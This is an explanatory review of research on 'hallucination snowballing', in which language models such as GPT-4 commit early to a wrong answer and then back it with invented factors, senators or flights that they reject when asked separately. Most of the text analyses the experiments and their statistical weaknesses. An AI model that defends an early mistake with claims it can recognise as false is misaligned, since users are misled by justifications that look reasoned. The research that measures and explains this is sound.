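# Snowballing justifications after a language model commits early to a wrong answer

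## What the pattern is and how a model comes to write it

A large language model sometimes gives a wrong answer and then supports it with more false claims, including some that it rejects when asked about them separately. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) named this effect "hallucination snowballing". In this field, a hallucination is a fluent false statement.

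"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" leads with an example in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was asked whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 answered no and gave 13 × 745 as the factorization. That product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not. The example illustrates the pattern clearly, but it doesn't measure how current models perform.

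### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far, meaning the user's question and whatever it has already written in reply, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a question *x* and a reply made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole reply is

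p(*y*₁ | *x*) × p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

The model chooses each later word based on the user's question and the text it has already written, including its first word, which the procedure never goes back to delete. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) describes the choice as a lottery that collapses. The model spreads its probability over several candidates until one is drawn and becomes part of the text. Chakrabarti also found that one false claim makes the next more likely in newer open models too.

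Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same reply. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice. Zero gives greedy decoding, and higher values shift probability towards less likely tokens. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so GPT-4's "no" was its most probable opening and not an unlucky draw. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that a greedy reply restarted from the middle will end the same way every time only because the procedure is deterministic, so the repetition is no evidence that the model had settled on its answer early.

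To test by hand whether 9677 is prime, you would try dividing it by the 25 primes up to 97. A language model does only a limited amount of computation per token. Zhang and colleagues argue, from theoretical results on the transformer architecture these models use, that a single step cannot test whether a number is prime if the number is large enough. Their argument relies on standard but unproved conjectures in complexity theory. When a reply opens with "yes" or "no", that answer is therefore close to a guess. GPT-4 opened this way 95.67% of the time on their three sets of questions. *Early commitment* means stating an answer before writing any of the reasoning needed to reach it.

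Once a model has answered "no" when asked whether a prime number is prime, the natural continuation is a factorization, but no true one exists. The model can invent one or take the answer back. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 take answers back in a limited number of cases. In the 2024 version of their paper, they suggest this is rare because people correct their drafts before publishing, so the text that models learn from seldom shows a writer making a mistake and then withdrawing it. That guess is plausible, but they did not train a model to test it.

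### Training, and the order of answer and reasoning

A model's habit of answering first comes from its training. Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token across a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on much less. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in their 2023 essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that capabilities come from pre-training, while fine-tuning heavily affects behaviour, so a model may have a capability but not display it in response to a given prompt. Two kinds of fine-tuning matter here. In *instruction tuning*, developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable replies. In *approval training*, they train it to produce replies that human raters, or a reward model imitating those raters, score highly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that instruction-tuned models in particular pick up the common human habit of saying yes or no first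 and explaining afterwards.

A reply in that order has an *answer-first format*. In a *reasoning-first format*, the model writes out steps before giving the answer, either in the reply itself or in hidden working before it. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long working before the visible reply, so these models reason first by default. They can still make false claims, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists several studies in which they hallucinate more than other models do.

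A model asked to reason step by step may still give its answer first. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to think step by step about whether 17077 is prime. It wrote "No", worked through the steps, and concluded that 17077 is prime. Its explanation was right even though its first answer was wrong, so a model does not always defend an early wrong answer.

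A model's answer can also be in effect settled before the model writes its steps. The steps are then *post-hoc reasoning*, even if they appear before the answer in the text. Researchers look for this in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads information from activations, such as the answer the model will give. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations to test whether this changes the model's behaviour, which a probe alone cannot show.

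### Ignorance, agreement and lying

A *snowballed claim* is a false claim that a model makes in support of its own earlier wrong answer but rejects when asked about it alone. Researchers check for this with a *separate-question test*, in which they ask the same model about the claim in a new conversation that doesn't include the earlier answer.

Many false claims don't qualify as snowballing because the model lacks the correct information. GPT-4 wrongly answered that a senator from North Carolina had attended Dartmouth College, and it named Willis Smith. When asked separately about Smith's education, it repeated the error and added a graduation year, so Zhang and colleagues do not count the claim as snowballing. A model that lacks the correct information may also give inconsistent answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes DeepSeek-V3 giving three different wrong dates in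 three attempts at one question, although it was prompted to give a date only if it knew it.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, developed a procedure for drawing this distinction. They asked three small open models each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with some randomness. They classed a model as ignorant if the right answer never appeared and as knowing if it appeared every time. In the second case, they then changed the prompt to see whether the model would still answer correctly. The distinction matters in practice because adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model and the setting, but never more than about 3% of the errors made from ignorance.

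Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a mistaken user, looks similar because the model also writes something false that it would not write otherwise. But in sycophancy the pressure comes from the user, and no user told GPT-4 that 9677 was composite. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated the effect of a model's own words by placing either "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn and then asking a different question about the same thing. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport, and the second whether it is physically demanding. The user's messages were identical in both versions, yet changing that one word shifted the second answer in 22 open models. Removing a single direction from the activations left at most 17% of that shift in any of them. The experiment shows that a model's earlier answer can by itself influence a later one, but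 not that this influence produces false justifications, because Armstrong chose the first answers and many of the questions are matters of opinion.

A separate literature covers false statements that the model did not write itself. *PHRBench* (2026) added either true or false statements to the prompts of science and coding questions, and the false ones lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 18 models.

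*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of lying: stating something one believes to be false, with the intention that the listener accept it as true. The paper tested models with prompts that gave them a reason to deceive, and compared the results with the same models' answers to neutral questions. GPT-4 had no such reason in the 9677 case. Its denial of the factorization when asked separately is some evidence that it believed the factorization was false, but no evidence that it intended the reader to accept it as true. Even the evidence about belief is limited, because the denial came in another conversation and doesn't show whether anything in the model registered the factorization as false while it was writing it.

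### What a rejection shows about knowledge

On their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues conclude from the high rate of rejection that the models have the knowledge needed to recognise their false claims. The strength of that conclusion depends on what "knowledge" means. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a modest definition, treating knowledge as "behaviorally accessible" when the model responds correctly under some tested condition. The separate-question test can show that a model has knowledge in this sense. GPT-4 could give the right verdict on 13 and 9677 with no new information and no change to its weights (the numbers fixed in training).

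Checking the claim is also easier than answering the original question. Checking whether 13 divides 9677 takes one division, while deciding whether 9677 is prime takes a search. A model can therefore check the claim without having known the answer to the original question. GPT-4's denial that 13 divides 9677 shows that it can do the check, but not that it already knew 9677 was prime and overrode that knowledge.

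Even that ability is less certain than it looks, because the correct answer is always "no" when a yes/no question restates a false claim. A model inclined to answer "no" would pass without doing any arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar bias in GPT-4 from this period. The March 2023 version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, which a test made only of primes could not have revealed. Chen and colleagues recorded the March version writing that 3 does not divide 4323, although 3 × 1441 = 4323. A fairer test would also include true claims, such as that 13 divides 9685.

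A general habit of denial cannot explain all the results, because GPT-3.5 rejected only 125 of its 339 false factorizations and GPT-4 accepted the false story about Willis Smith. But such a habit could still explain why GPT-4 rejected 346 of 374 factorizations.

A single correct answer is weak evidence that a model believes something, because the model may still fail on closely related questions. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) calls this "brittle belief". The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, as cited in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), would require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before attributing a belief to a model. Ren and colleagues partly meet this standard by asking the neutral question three times, adding two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no question, and recording "no belief" if the answers conflict.

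A rejection also does not prove that the early answer caused the false claim, because models contradict themselves for many reasons. In one case that Simhi and colleagues report, Gemma-2-9B correctly named a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, then called it a pentagon when prompted to be factual, although it had made no earlier mistake. To show that the early answer is responsible, an experiment has to change only that answer.

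### Two rates that can move apart

The *error rate* is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. The *snowballing rate* is the share of its wrong answers whose supporting claim it rejects in the separate-question test. The denominators differ, and this causes a good deal of confusion. Suppose a model answers the same hundred questions in each format:

| | Answer-first | Reasoning-first |
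|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong answers with a rejected claim | 72 | 9 |
| Error rate | 80% | 10% |
| Snowballing rate | 90% | 90% |

Reasoning first removed 63 of the 72 snowballed answers, but the snowballing rate did not change. Both the error rate and the snowballing rate are needed to see that there are fewer mistakes but the remaining ones are of the same kind as before.

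When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.40% to 3.87%. Its snowballing rate, the share of wrong answers that included a claim the model rejected when asked about it separately, rose from 87.03% to 94.90%. The number of such answers still fell, from 1,086 to 55 out of 1,500 questions.

The snowballing rate is also erratic when a model makes few errors. Under the same prompt, GPT-3.5 made two mistakes on the prime numbers and neither snowballed, but the resulting 0% counts as much in its published average as the 88.5% from 139 mistakes on another task. The rate can also rise because a model has improved. If a model gets better at division but still invents the same factorizations, it will reject more of them when asked about them separately, so its snowballing rate will go up even though it justifies wrong answers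 no more often than before.

Given both rates, we can ask three questions about the evidence. Does stating the answer first lead a model to make false supporting claims it would not otherwise make? Does writing the reasoning first reduce snowballing itself, or only the number of wrong answers that can trigger it? And does approval training make a model more likely to defend an early mistake than to withdraw it?

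## The test in which models reject their own justifications

The finding that models reject their own justifications comes mainly from one experiment. Zhang and colleagues ran it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in April and May 2023, and added LLaMA-2-70B-chat, then the leading open model, for the 2024 version of their paper. They used a direct prompt, which gave the question without worked examples or advice on how to reason.

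### Three sets of questions, each with one right answer

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when a question invites an immediate answer that the model cannot compute in one step. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions of this kind.

The prime set asks whether a number is prime, using randomly chosen primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer is always "yes". The senator set asks whether any US senator ever represented a given state and had a given college as their alma mater. The researchers picked twelve well-known colleges, leaving out those on a published list of the ten most common among members of Congress. They then removed by hand every pairing of state and college that matched a real senator, so the right answer is always "no". The flight set lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, named by letters, and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city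 to another. The right answer is again always "no".

The 500 flight questions are the same puzzle with different letters for the cities. The flights form two separate networks of seven cities each. In each network, a starting city has flights to two others, and each of those has flights to two more. The question always asks for a route from the starting city of one network to an endpoint of the other.

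All the questions in a set have the same right answer, which makes the false claims easy to find. A model that wrongly calls a number composite has to produce factors. A model that wrongly says there was such a senator has to name one, and a model that wrongly says there is a route has to include a flight that isn't on the list. If the prime set had included composite numbers, some wrong answers would have been "yes, it is prime", which doesn't require a specific false claim to support it.

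The design, though, makes the error rate a poor guide to how often GPT-4 was wrong about yes/no questions in general. GPT-4 got 83.40% of these questions wrong, while random guessing would get half wrong. An error rate that far above chance mostly reflects which answer the model tended to guess first on each set of questions.

### From the reply to the separate question

GPT-3.5 opened with "yes" or "no" 98.40% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4. In most of the other replies, the model still committed to an answer within a few tokens, for example by starting with "There is no record of". Whenever GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered wrongly, it then gave a justification.

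The researchers then extracted the false claim from each justification. For the prime and senator questions, they showed GPT-3.5 one example and had it list the factors or the name. They checked 30 of these extractions and found no mistakes. For the flight questions, they read the routes themselves and picked out the flight that didn't exist. They warn that these methods may not work for other models, which might justify a wrong answer differently.

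Zhang and colleagues put each claim back to the same model in a new session. GPT-4 had written that 9791 factors into 13 and 751, whose product is actually 9763. The researchers asked it in two separate questions whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and by 751, and told it to answer only yes or no. GPT-4 answered "no" both times. The researchers don't say whether a model had to reject both factors or just one to be counted as recognising its error. A model guessing at random would pass 75% of the time if one rejection is enough, and 25% of the time if it takes two.

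For the flight questions, the new session included the whole list of flights again. In one example, GPT-4 had given a route from F to I through H, K, G and B. Four of the five flights were on the list, but GPT-4 had invented the one from K to G, which joined the two networks. When asked in the new session whether K to G was a valid flight, GPT-4 answered that it was not.

The senator questions came in pairs, one about the state and one about the college. GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. Asked separately, it answered that he represented New Hampshire but that his alma mater was Bowdoin College, not Pennsylvania. But its original reply had also said that Hale graduated from Bowdoin and later attended Pennsylvania's law school, which is consistent with calling Bowdoin his alma mater. The separate question therefore didn't quite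 test GPT-4's original claim, and this published example is weaker evidence of a contradiction than it looks.

### Results under the direct prompt

| | Flights | Primes | Senators | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, error rate | 82.0% | 67.8% | 30.6% | 60.13% |
| GPT-3.5, snowballing rate | 96.6% | 36.9% | 68.6% | 67.37% |
| GPT-4, error rate | 88.4% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 83.40% |
| GPT-4, snowballing rate | 94.3% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 87.03% |
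| LLaMA-2-70B, error rate | 97.4% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 66.67% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, snowballing rate | 97.3% | 86.7% | 97.0% | 93.67% |

One of these published figures is wrong. For GPT-3.5 on senators, Zhang and colleagues report 98 rejections out of 153 errors, which is 64.1%, not the published 68.6%. If the counts are right, GPT-3.5's mean snowballing rate is 65.9%.

GPT-4 made more errors than GPT-3.5 on every set, although most people considered it the better model. The gap was widest on senators, where GPT-4 answered 435 times that a matching senator existed and GPT-3.5 did so 153 times.

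GPT-3.5 accepted 63% of its own false factorizations of primes when asked about them separately, so most of its errors on that set were not snowballing. This is easy to miss in its mean rejection rate of 67.37%, which averages rates close to 97% and 37%.

### Different sampling, and a rerun in 2024

With greedy decoding, a model always picks the most probable opening word, even if it is only slightly more probable than the alternative. The researchers therefore repeated the test at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. GPT-4's mean error rate fell from 83.40% with greedy decoding to 82.53% at 0.6 and 81.67% at 0.9, and its snowballing rate fell from 87.03% to 86.13% and 84.87%. The other two models' rates changed about as little. The wrong openings were evidently much more probable than the alternatives, since random sampling would often have reversed a small difference.

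The researchers also tried beam search, which keeps several candidate replies going at once and favours the one that is most probable as a whole. This could help because a reply that opens with the wrong answer must then invent something, and the invention might make it less probable than a reply with a better opening. OpenAI's interface didn't offer beam search, so they tested only LLaMA-2, with ten candidates. Its errors on primes fell from 248 to 176, but its errors on senators rose from 265 to 365, which suggests that inventing a senator doesn't lower a reply's probability much. The mean error rate stayed at 66.67%, and the mean snowballing rate fell slightly, from 93.67% to 89.93%.

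OpenAI kept updating its models, so the researchers ran the direct prompt again in March 2024. GPT-4's mean error rate was then 75.90% and its mean snowballing rate was 93.40%. The mean error rate combines large changes in opposite directions. GPT-4's errors on senators dropped from 435 to 263, while its errors on primes rose from 374 to 494 out of 500.

GPT-3.5's averages from the rerun are unreliable because two tables disagree on how many senator questions it got wrong. The table of errors lists 371 wrong answers, while the table of rejections lists 363 rejections out of 471. The published mean error rate (88.60%) uses 371 and the mean snowballing rate (90.70%) uses 471, so they can't both be right. If 371 is correct, the mean snowballing rate would be 97.6%, and if 471 is correct, the mean error rate would be 95.3%. Either way, GPT-3.5 did worse than in 2023, and its snowballing rate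 on primes, which doesn't depend on the disputed number, rose from 36.9% to 99.4%.

### When "no" is almost always the right answer

That jump could reflect better division or just a stronger inclination to answer "no", and it is impossible to tell which from the prime set. A program that answered "no" to every yes/no question and made up factors when asked about a prime would get all 500 primes wrong and then reject every one of its own factors, so its error rate and snowballing rate would both be 100%. In the rerun, GPT-4 had an error rate of 98.8% and a snowballing rate of 96.8% on this set, while GPT-3.5 had rates of 94.6% and 99.4%.

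Such a program is not far-fetched, since Chen and colleagues also saw the June 2023 version of GPT-4 call almost every number composite.

Guessing "no" can be reasonable, because statements of these kinds are usually false. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, and only one number in 13 is divisible by 13. Whichever college is named, most senators did not attend it. Of the 182 possible direct flights among 14 cities, the list contains 12. Someone who knew only how often such statements are true would answer "no" to every separate question about a false claim, and would be right every time.

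Adding true claims to the test would expose such guessing. A model that rejects 92.5% of false factors can tell them from true ones if it rejects only 5% of the true ones, but hardly at all if it rejects 90%. Zhang and colleagues report only the rejections of false claims. Their senator questions included some true claims by accident, because the person a model named had often really represented the state. In the published examples, GPT-4 correctly answers "yes" to these, but the researchers don't report how often this happened.

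The true claims also have to be about as hard as the false ones. Chen and colleagues added 500 random composite numbers to the 500 primes, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 classified most of the primes and most of the composites correctly. Because the composites were random, many were even or ended in 5. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* used only composites that were products of two primes greater than 30, and the same version called almost every number prime. The easy composites probably account for much of the difference. A control made of numbers like 9685, which is obviously divisible by 5, would likewise make a model look better at checking factors than it is.

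### How strongly models lean towards "no"

How much this objection matters depends on whether models tend to answer "no" to questions like these. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-4o and three small open models. They asked each question both as a yes/no question and as a choice between two statements, and measured how much more the models favoured the negative answer in the yes/no form. They also sorted the questions by whether each model knew the answer, had it wrong, or lacked the relevant knowledge. The bias towards "no" was strongest when models lacked the knowledge, where it appeared in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset.

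Song and colleagues then let the models reply that the question was unanswerable. GPT-4o gave up only 7.2% of its correct "no" answers when it had the relevant knowledge, but 55.4% when it lacked that knowledge. More than half of its correct denials in the second case were apparently guesses. The comparison is a little circular, because the researchers identified missing knowledge partly by whether the model had already declined to answer. It still shows that a model can correctly answer "no" without having the knowledge, and it suggests adding the same option to the separate-question test.

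Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar tendency in five models, using English legal texts. When asked to choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", GPT-4o chose the first 2,129 times and the second 1,265 times. When asked whether the first label applied, it answered "no" 2,145 times. When asked whether it disagreed with the first label, so that "no" meant accepting the label, it answered "no" only 1,476 times. A tendency to reject whatever label the question proposes fits both results better than Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. Either tendency would be a concern for the separate-question test, which proposes a claim and checks whether the model rejects it.

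*C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese benchmark of true-or-false and other questions, also finds that most models, including GPT-4, reject true statements more often than they accept false ones. But according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), current models still have extreme preferences between "yes" and "no", with some favouring "yes" and others "no". That benchmark therefore scores each model on whichever kind of question it does worse at. Under that rule, a model in this test that rejected 92.5% of false factors but accepted only 10% of true ones would score 10%. A model that favours "yes" would have the opposite problem in the original test, because it would accept false claims it could have refuted and its snowballing rate would come out too low.

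### What survives the objection

The senator and flight sets give better evidence of snowballing than the primes. In both, the wrong first answer is "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would make no errors and have nothing to reject. A model counts as snowballing only if it answers "yes" and then "no". GPT-4 did this in 740 of its 877 wrong replies on the two sets in 2023.

Guessing could still produce some of these reversals. A state has had many senators, so it seems likely that at least one went to a given college, but unlikely that any particular senator did. A model that knew neither answer could reasonably guess "yes" to the broad question and "no" to the narrow one, but it couldn't name the right college. Counting only the rejections that named the right college would be a stricter test, but the researchers didn't do that.

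The flight results are the hardest to explain as guesses because the prompt contains everything the model needs both times. Song and colleagues also found that supplying the relevant information reduces the tendency to answer "no". All three models rejected more than 94% of their own invented flights. However, rejecting a flight only requires checking a list of 12, so it doesn't show that the model could have answered the original question.

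The test therefore shows that in 2023 and 2024 these models often defended wrong answers with claims they would deny when asked directly. On the flight questions, at least, this was not because they lacked information. The exact percentages are less reliable, especially for the questions about primes. The test also does not establish that the wrong answer caused the false claim, because no version of it changes only that answer. Zhang and colleagues present this cause as a hypothesis and note that they studied only question answering in English.

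### Later studies

Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of the test, with both the original questions and the separate ones, on any leading model of 2025 or 2026. The most recent models tested this way are the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI served in March 2024.

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) came closest to reusing the original design. It tested 14 models on all three question sets, and its prompt for the prime-number questions told the model to answer yes or no first and then give any factorization. The score was the average share of false items in a reply, counting both the yes/no answer and the factors, names or flights offered in support. GPT-4 scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B 0.87. RedPajama-3B had the best score, 0.39, although it is a small model that did much worse than GPT-4 at summarizing text and writing biographies. This is another sign that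 when every question in a set has the same right answer, the scores partly reward a bias toward that answer. *HALoGEN* never asked the models about their claims separately, so its scores cannot be converted into snowballing rates.

The researchers used C4, a large public collection of web text, as a stand-in for the training data of several Llama models, and found that it commonly contained the correct information about where a senator had studied. This makes it less likely that the models had never encountered the facts, though a model can train on a fact and still be unable to recall it.

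*SCE* (2025) also reuses the prime-number and senator questions, but with ready-made wrong answers such as "No, it is not a prime number." The models were not judging their own claims, so this isn't a replication either.

*From Architecture to Output* (2026) gives some idea of how often models build on a wrong answer when the questions aren't designed to make them do so. It put 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to each of three newer open models and counted the replies that stated a wrong fact and then made at least one further claim based on it. The smallest model, ALLaM-2-7B, wrote 87 such replies, Qwen3.6-27B wrote 21 and GPT-OSS-120B wrote 20. For the two larger models, that is about one question in ten, far below the rates on the three original sets. The criterion is also looser, because it doesn't require the model to reject the later claim when asked.

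The most direct evidence from recent leading models comes from logic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a proof in which GPT-5.2 inferred a statement A15 from "A16 or A15". The inference is invalid because A16 alone could be true. When asked repeatedly about that step by itself, GPT-5.2 reliably judged it invalid and gave the obvious counterexample. Gemini 3.1 committed a textbook fallacy by inferring A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10". When asked about the step separately, it rejected it and rated the error's difficulty 1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

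The counterexample makes the GPT-5.2 case stronger than most of the 2023 results, because a mere preference for "no" wouldn't produce one. These cases show that leading models of 2026 still write things they can easily recognise as false. They don't show how often an early wrong answer leads models to do this, because they are individual cases and the errors are slips in the middle of a proof, not attempts to support a wrong answer given at the start.

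## How a stated error shapes the claims that follow

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 10733 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 answered no and gave the factorization 3 × 3577, which equals 10731. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 said that 10733 is not divisible by 3.

Once a reply reads "No, it can be factored into", the sentence needs a number, and the only choice left is which one. Because the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to 100%, a number can be very likely to come next even if the model would probably answer "no" to a separate yes-or-no question about whether it is a factor.

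Some invented figures make this easier to follow. Suppose there are only four candidates, and the model divides the probability between them in proportion to how likely it finds each one when asked separately:

| Candidate | Chance of "yes" when asked if it is a factor | Chance of coming next after "factored into" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 40% |
| 7 | 4% | 27% |
| 11 | 3% | 20% |
| 13 | 2% | 13% |

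In a new conversation, this model would reject each candidate factor of 10733 at least 94% of the time. But in the middle of a sentence factoring 10733, greedy decoding writes 3 every time. The sentence then requires a second factor, and 10733 divided by 3 is about 3577.67, so no whole number can complete it truthfully.

The model could still retract its answer by writing something like "actually, it is prime". If it had a 2% chance of doing so at each of three points in the reply (another invented figure), it would finish without retracting the answer 94% of the time.

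The wrong answer leads to a false factor because no true factor could complete the sentence, so this explanation doesn't require a general tendency towards consistency. Zhang and colleagues propose more broadly that models learn to continue a text consistently with what it already contains. They suspect that one mistake also sets off others in open-ended writing. That would include errors the first mistake doesn't require, such as a wrong job title in a biography that began with a wrong birth date. The evidence for this broader effect is more mixed.

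### Correct text in training, flawed text in use

During pre-training, a model predicts each token of a document from the document's preceding tokens. When it writes a reply, it predicts each token from its own earlier text, including any errors. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. They worry that one wrong token gives the model a context unlike those it was trained on, which makes another error more likely.

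Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, set limits on how much harm this can do. If a model's average error per token is ε when the preceding text is correct, its total extra error *R* over *T* tokens of its own writing satisfies

*T*ε ≤ *R* ≤ *T*²ε.

For 100 tokens and an average error of 0.01, the total error could be anywhere from 1, if errors don't build up at all, to 100, if the error per token keeps growing as the text gets longer. When Arora and colleagues had a small version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages, the total grew almost in proportion to the square of the length. With greedy decoding, it was about 61% larger than it would have been without any build-up.

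He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia text and had it continue either real passages or passages it had written itself. Its scores for quality and variety were less than 1% better after real passages than after its own, and the gap hardly grew with the length of the passage. The model even wrote fairly good text after passages whose words had been scrambled.

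Arora and colleagues measured how far GPT-2's probabilities differed from those of a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia, and He and colleagues mostly measured how closely generated text resembled human text. Neither study checked facts, and both used models far smaller than today's, so they reveal little about whether one false claim leads to another.

Snowballing differs from a well-known argument about errors in long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts that the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that if each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that all *n* tokens are right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1%, that chance falls to half after 69 tokens. Because the formula keeps *e* constant, a longer answer is more likely to contain an error even though no error affects another. In snowballing, *e* rises after an error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* also points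 to evidence that error rates sometimes fall later in a text, which a constant *e* can't explain either.

*Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) reports "snowball errors" in the working that three small models wrote for school maths problems. It estimates that the loss of information grew faster than linearly with the length of the working. But models usually write more when a problem is harder, so some of that loss may come from the difficulty of the problems.

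### Why models seldom take a claim back

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, suggest that models seldom correct themselves immediately because writers delete their mistakes, which leaves few corrections to learn from. To test whether such examples would help, they trained models from scratch on computer-generated maths problems. Some models saw only correct solutions, while others saw solutions in which a wrong step was sometimes followed immediately by its correction. The models trained on corrections solved more problems after the same amount of training text. Even when about half the steps in their training data came with an inserted error, these models wrote mostly correct steps and corrected themselves when they made a mistake.

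Ye and colleagues also examined models trained only on correct solutions. The most common mistake was to start calculating a quantity before working out the values it depended on. In about 60% of these cases, a probe of the model's activations right after it named the quantity could detect that the quantity wasn't ready to be calculated, but the model continued anyway. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model can assess a quantity properly only after naming it, when it can no longer delete the name.

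The separate-question test cannot provide this kind of evidence, which comes from the same moment as the mistake. The evidence also shows that a model can contain information about an error without using it. But the models were trained on artificial problems, and nobody ran such a probe on GPT-4 while it was producing false factors.

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found a similar benefit in Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. A model trained on searches that included mistakes and backtracking was 25% more accurate than models trained only on the best route to each solution. Models can evidently learn to abandon a wrong path if their training text contains examples of doing so. The shortage of such examples is therefore a plausible reason for snowballing in ordinary models, though neither experiment measured snowballed claims.

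### Changing one word of an earlier answer

Armstrong provides the cleanest evidence that a model's own words influence its later answers, because only the forced "Yes" or "No" to the first question changes. It has six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects, ranging from chess to politicians. Pairing each subject's questions in both orders gives 3,600 pairs.

Armstrong measures the second answer in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

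ℓ = log *P*(Yes) − log *P*(No).

The effect of the first answer, which Armstrong calls the *coupling*, is the difference between the two versions of the conversation:

κ(*q*₁, *q*₂) = ℓ(*q*₂ | first answer Yes) − ℓ(*q*₂ | first answer No).

Suppose a model has an 80% probability of saying that chess is physically demanding after "Yes, it's a sport" and a 60% probability after "No". The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and the coupling is the difference between them, 0.98. A coupling of zero would mean that the first answer made no difference. Switching the first answer changed the probability of a second "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by an average of 71 points in the other, the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

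To find out how the first answer has this effect, Armstrong recorded the activations *h* at the forced answer and subtracted one version from the other:

*d* = *h*(Yes) − *h*(No).

This gives a direction for each question. The more alike the directions of two questions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be. Averaging over the questions gives a single shared direction *g*, and Armstrong removed it with the update

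*h* ← *h* − ((*h* · *g*) − *m*)*g*,

which replaces the part of the activations that lies along *g* with its average value *m* in ordinary text. In the 19 instruction-tuned models, this left an average of 6% of the coupling, with 17% as the worst case. Removing a random direction instead left between 75% and 106%, so the result isn't just a side effect of tampering with the activations.

However, removing the shared direction from Qwen3-1.7B also reversed 28% of the model's answers to questions asked on their own, with no earlier answer to influence them. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of the model's general leaning towards yes or no.

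In 15 of the 22 models, a first "yes" made a second "yes" less likely in more than half the question pairs. Sometimes this makes sense, because someone who considers chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a first "yes" made a second more likely in only 12% of pairs when the model was told to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and in 81% when it was told to answer as a helpful assistant. The questions were the same both times, so their meaning cannot explain the reversal. Instruction-tuned models also showed the negative effect more often than their base versions, though Armstrong could compare only three pairs of models.

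These results differ considerably from snowballing as Zhang and colleagues described it. The first answers were forced, and many of the questions were matters of opinion. The models also replied in one word, so they could not justify anything, and reasoning mode was switched off in those that had one.

### A history full of wrong answers

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half its runs.

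To find the reason, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones and controlled what share were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if it changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong. The models were still less accurate on turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect on that turn when their history had no errors, but they also got worse as errors increased.

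This is the best evidence here for the broader effect that Zhang and colleagues suspected, because a wrong total on turn 40 does not require a mistake on turn 100. Sinha and colleagues connect it to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. After a long run of wrong totals, the model continues the pattern by producing more of them. Sinha and colleagues also mention snowballing as a related finding.

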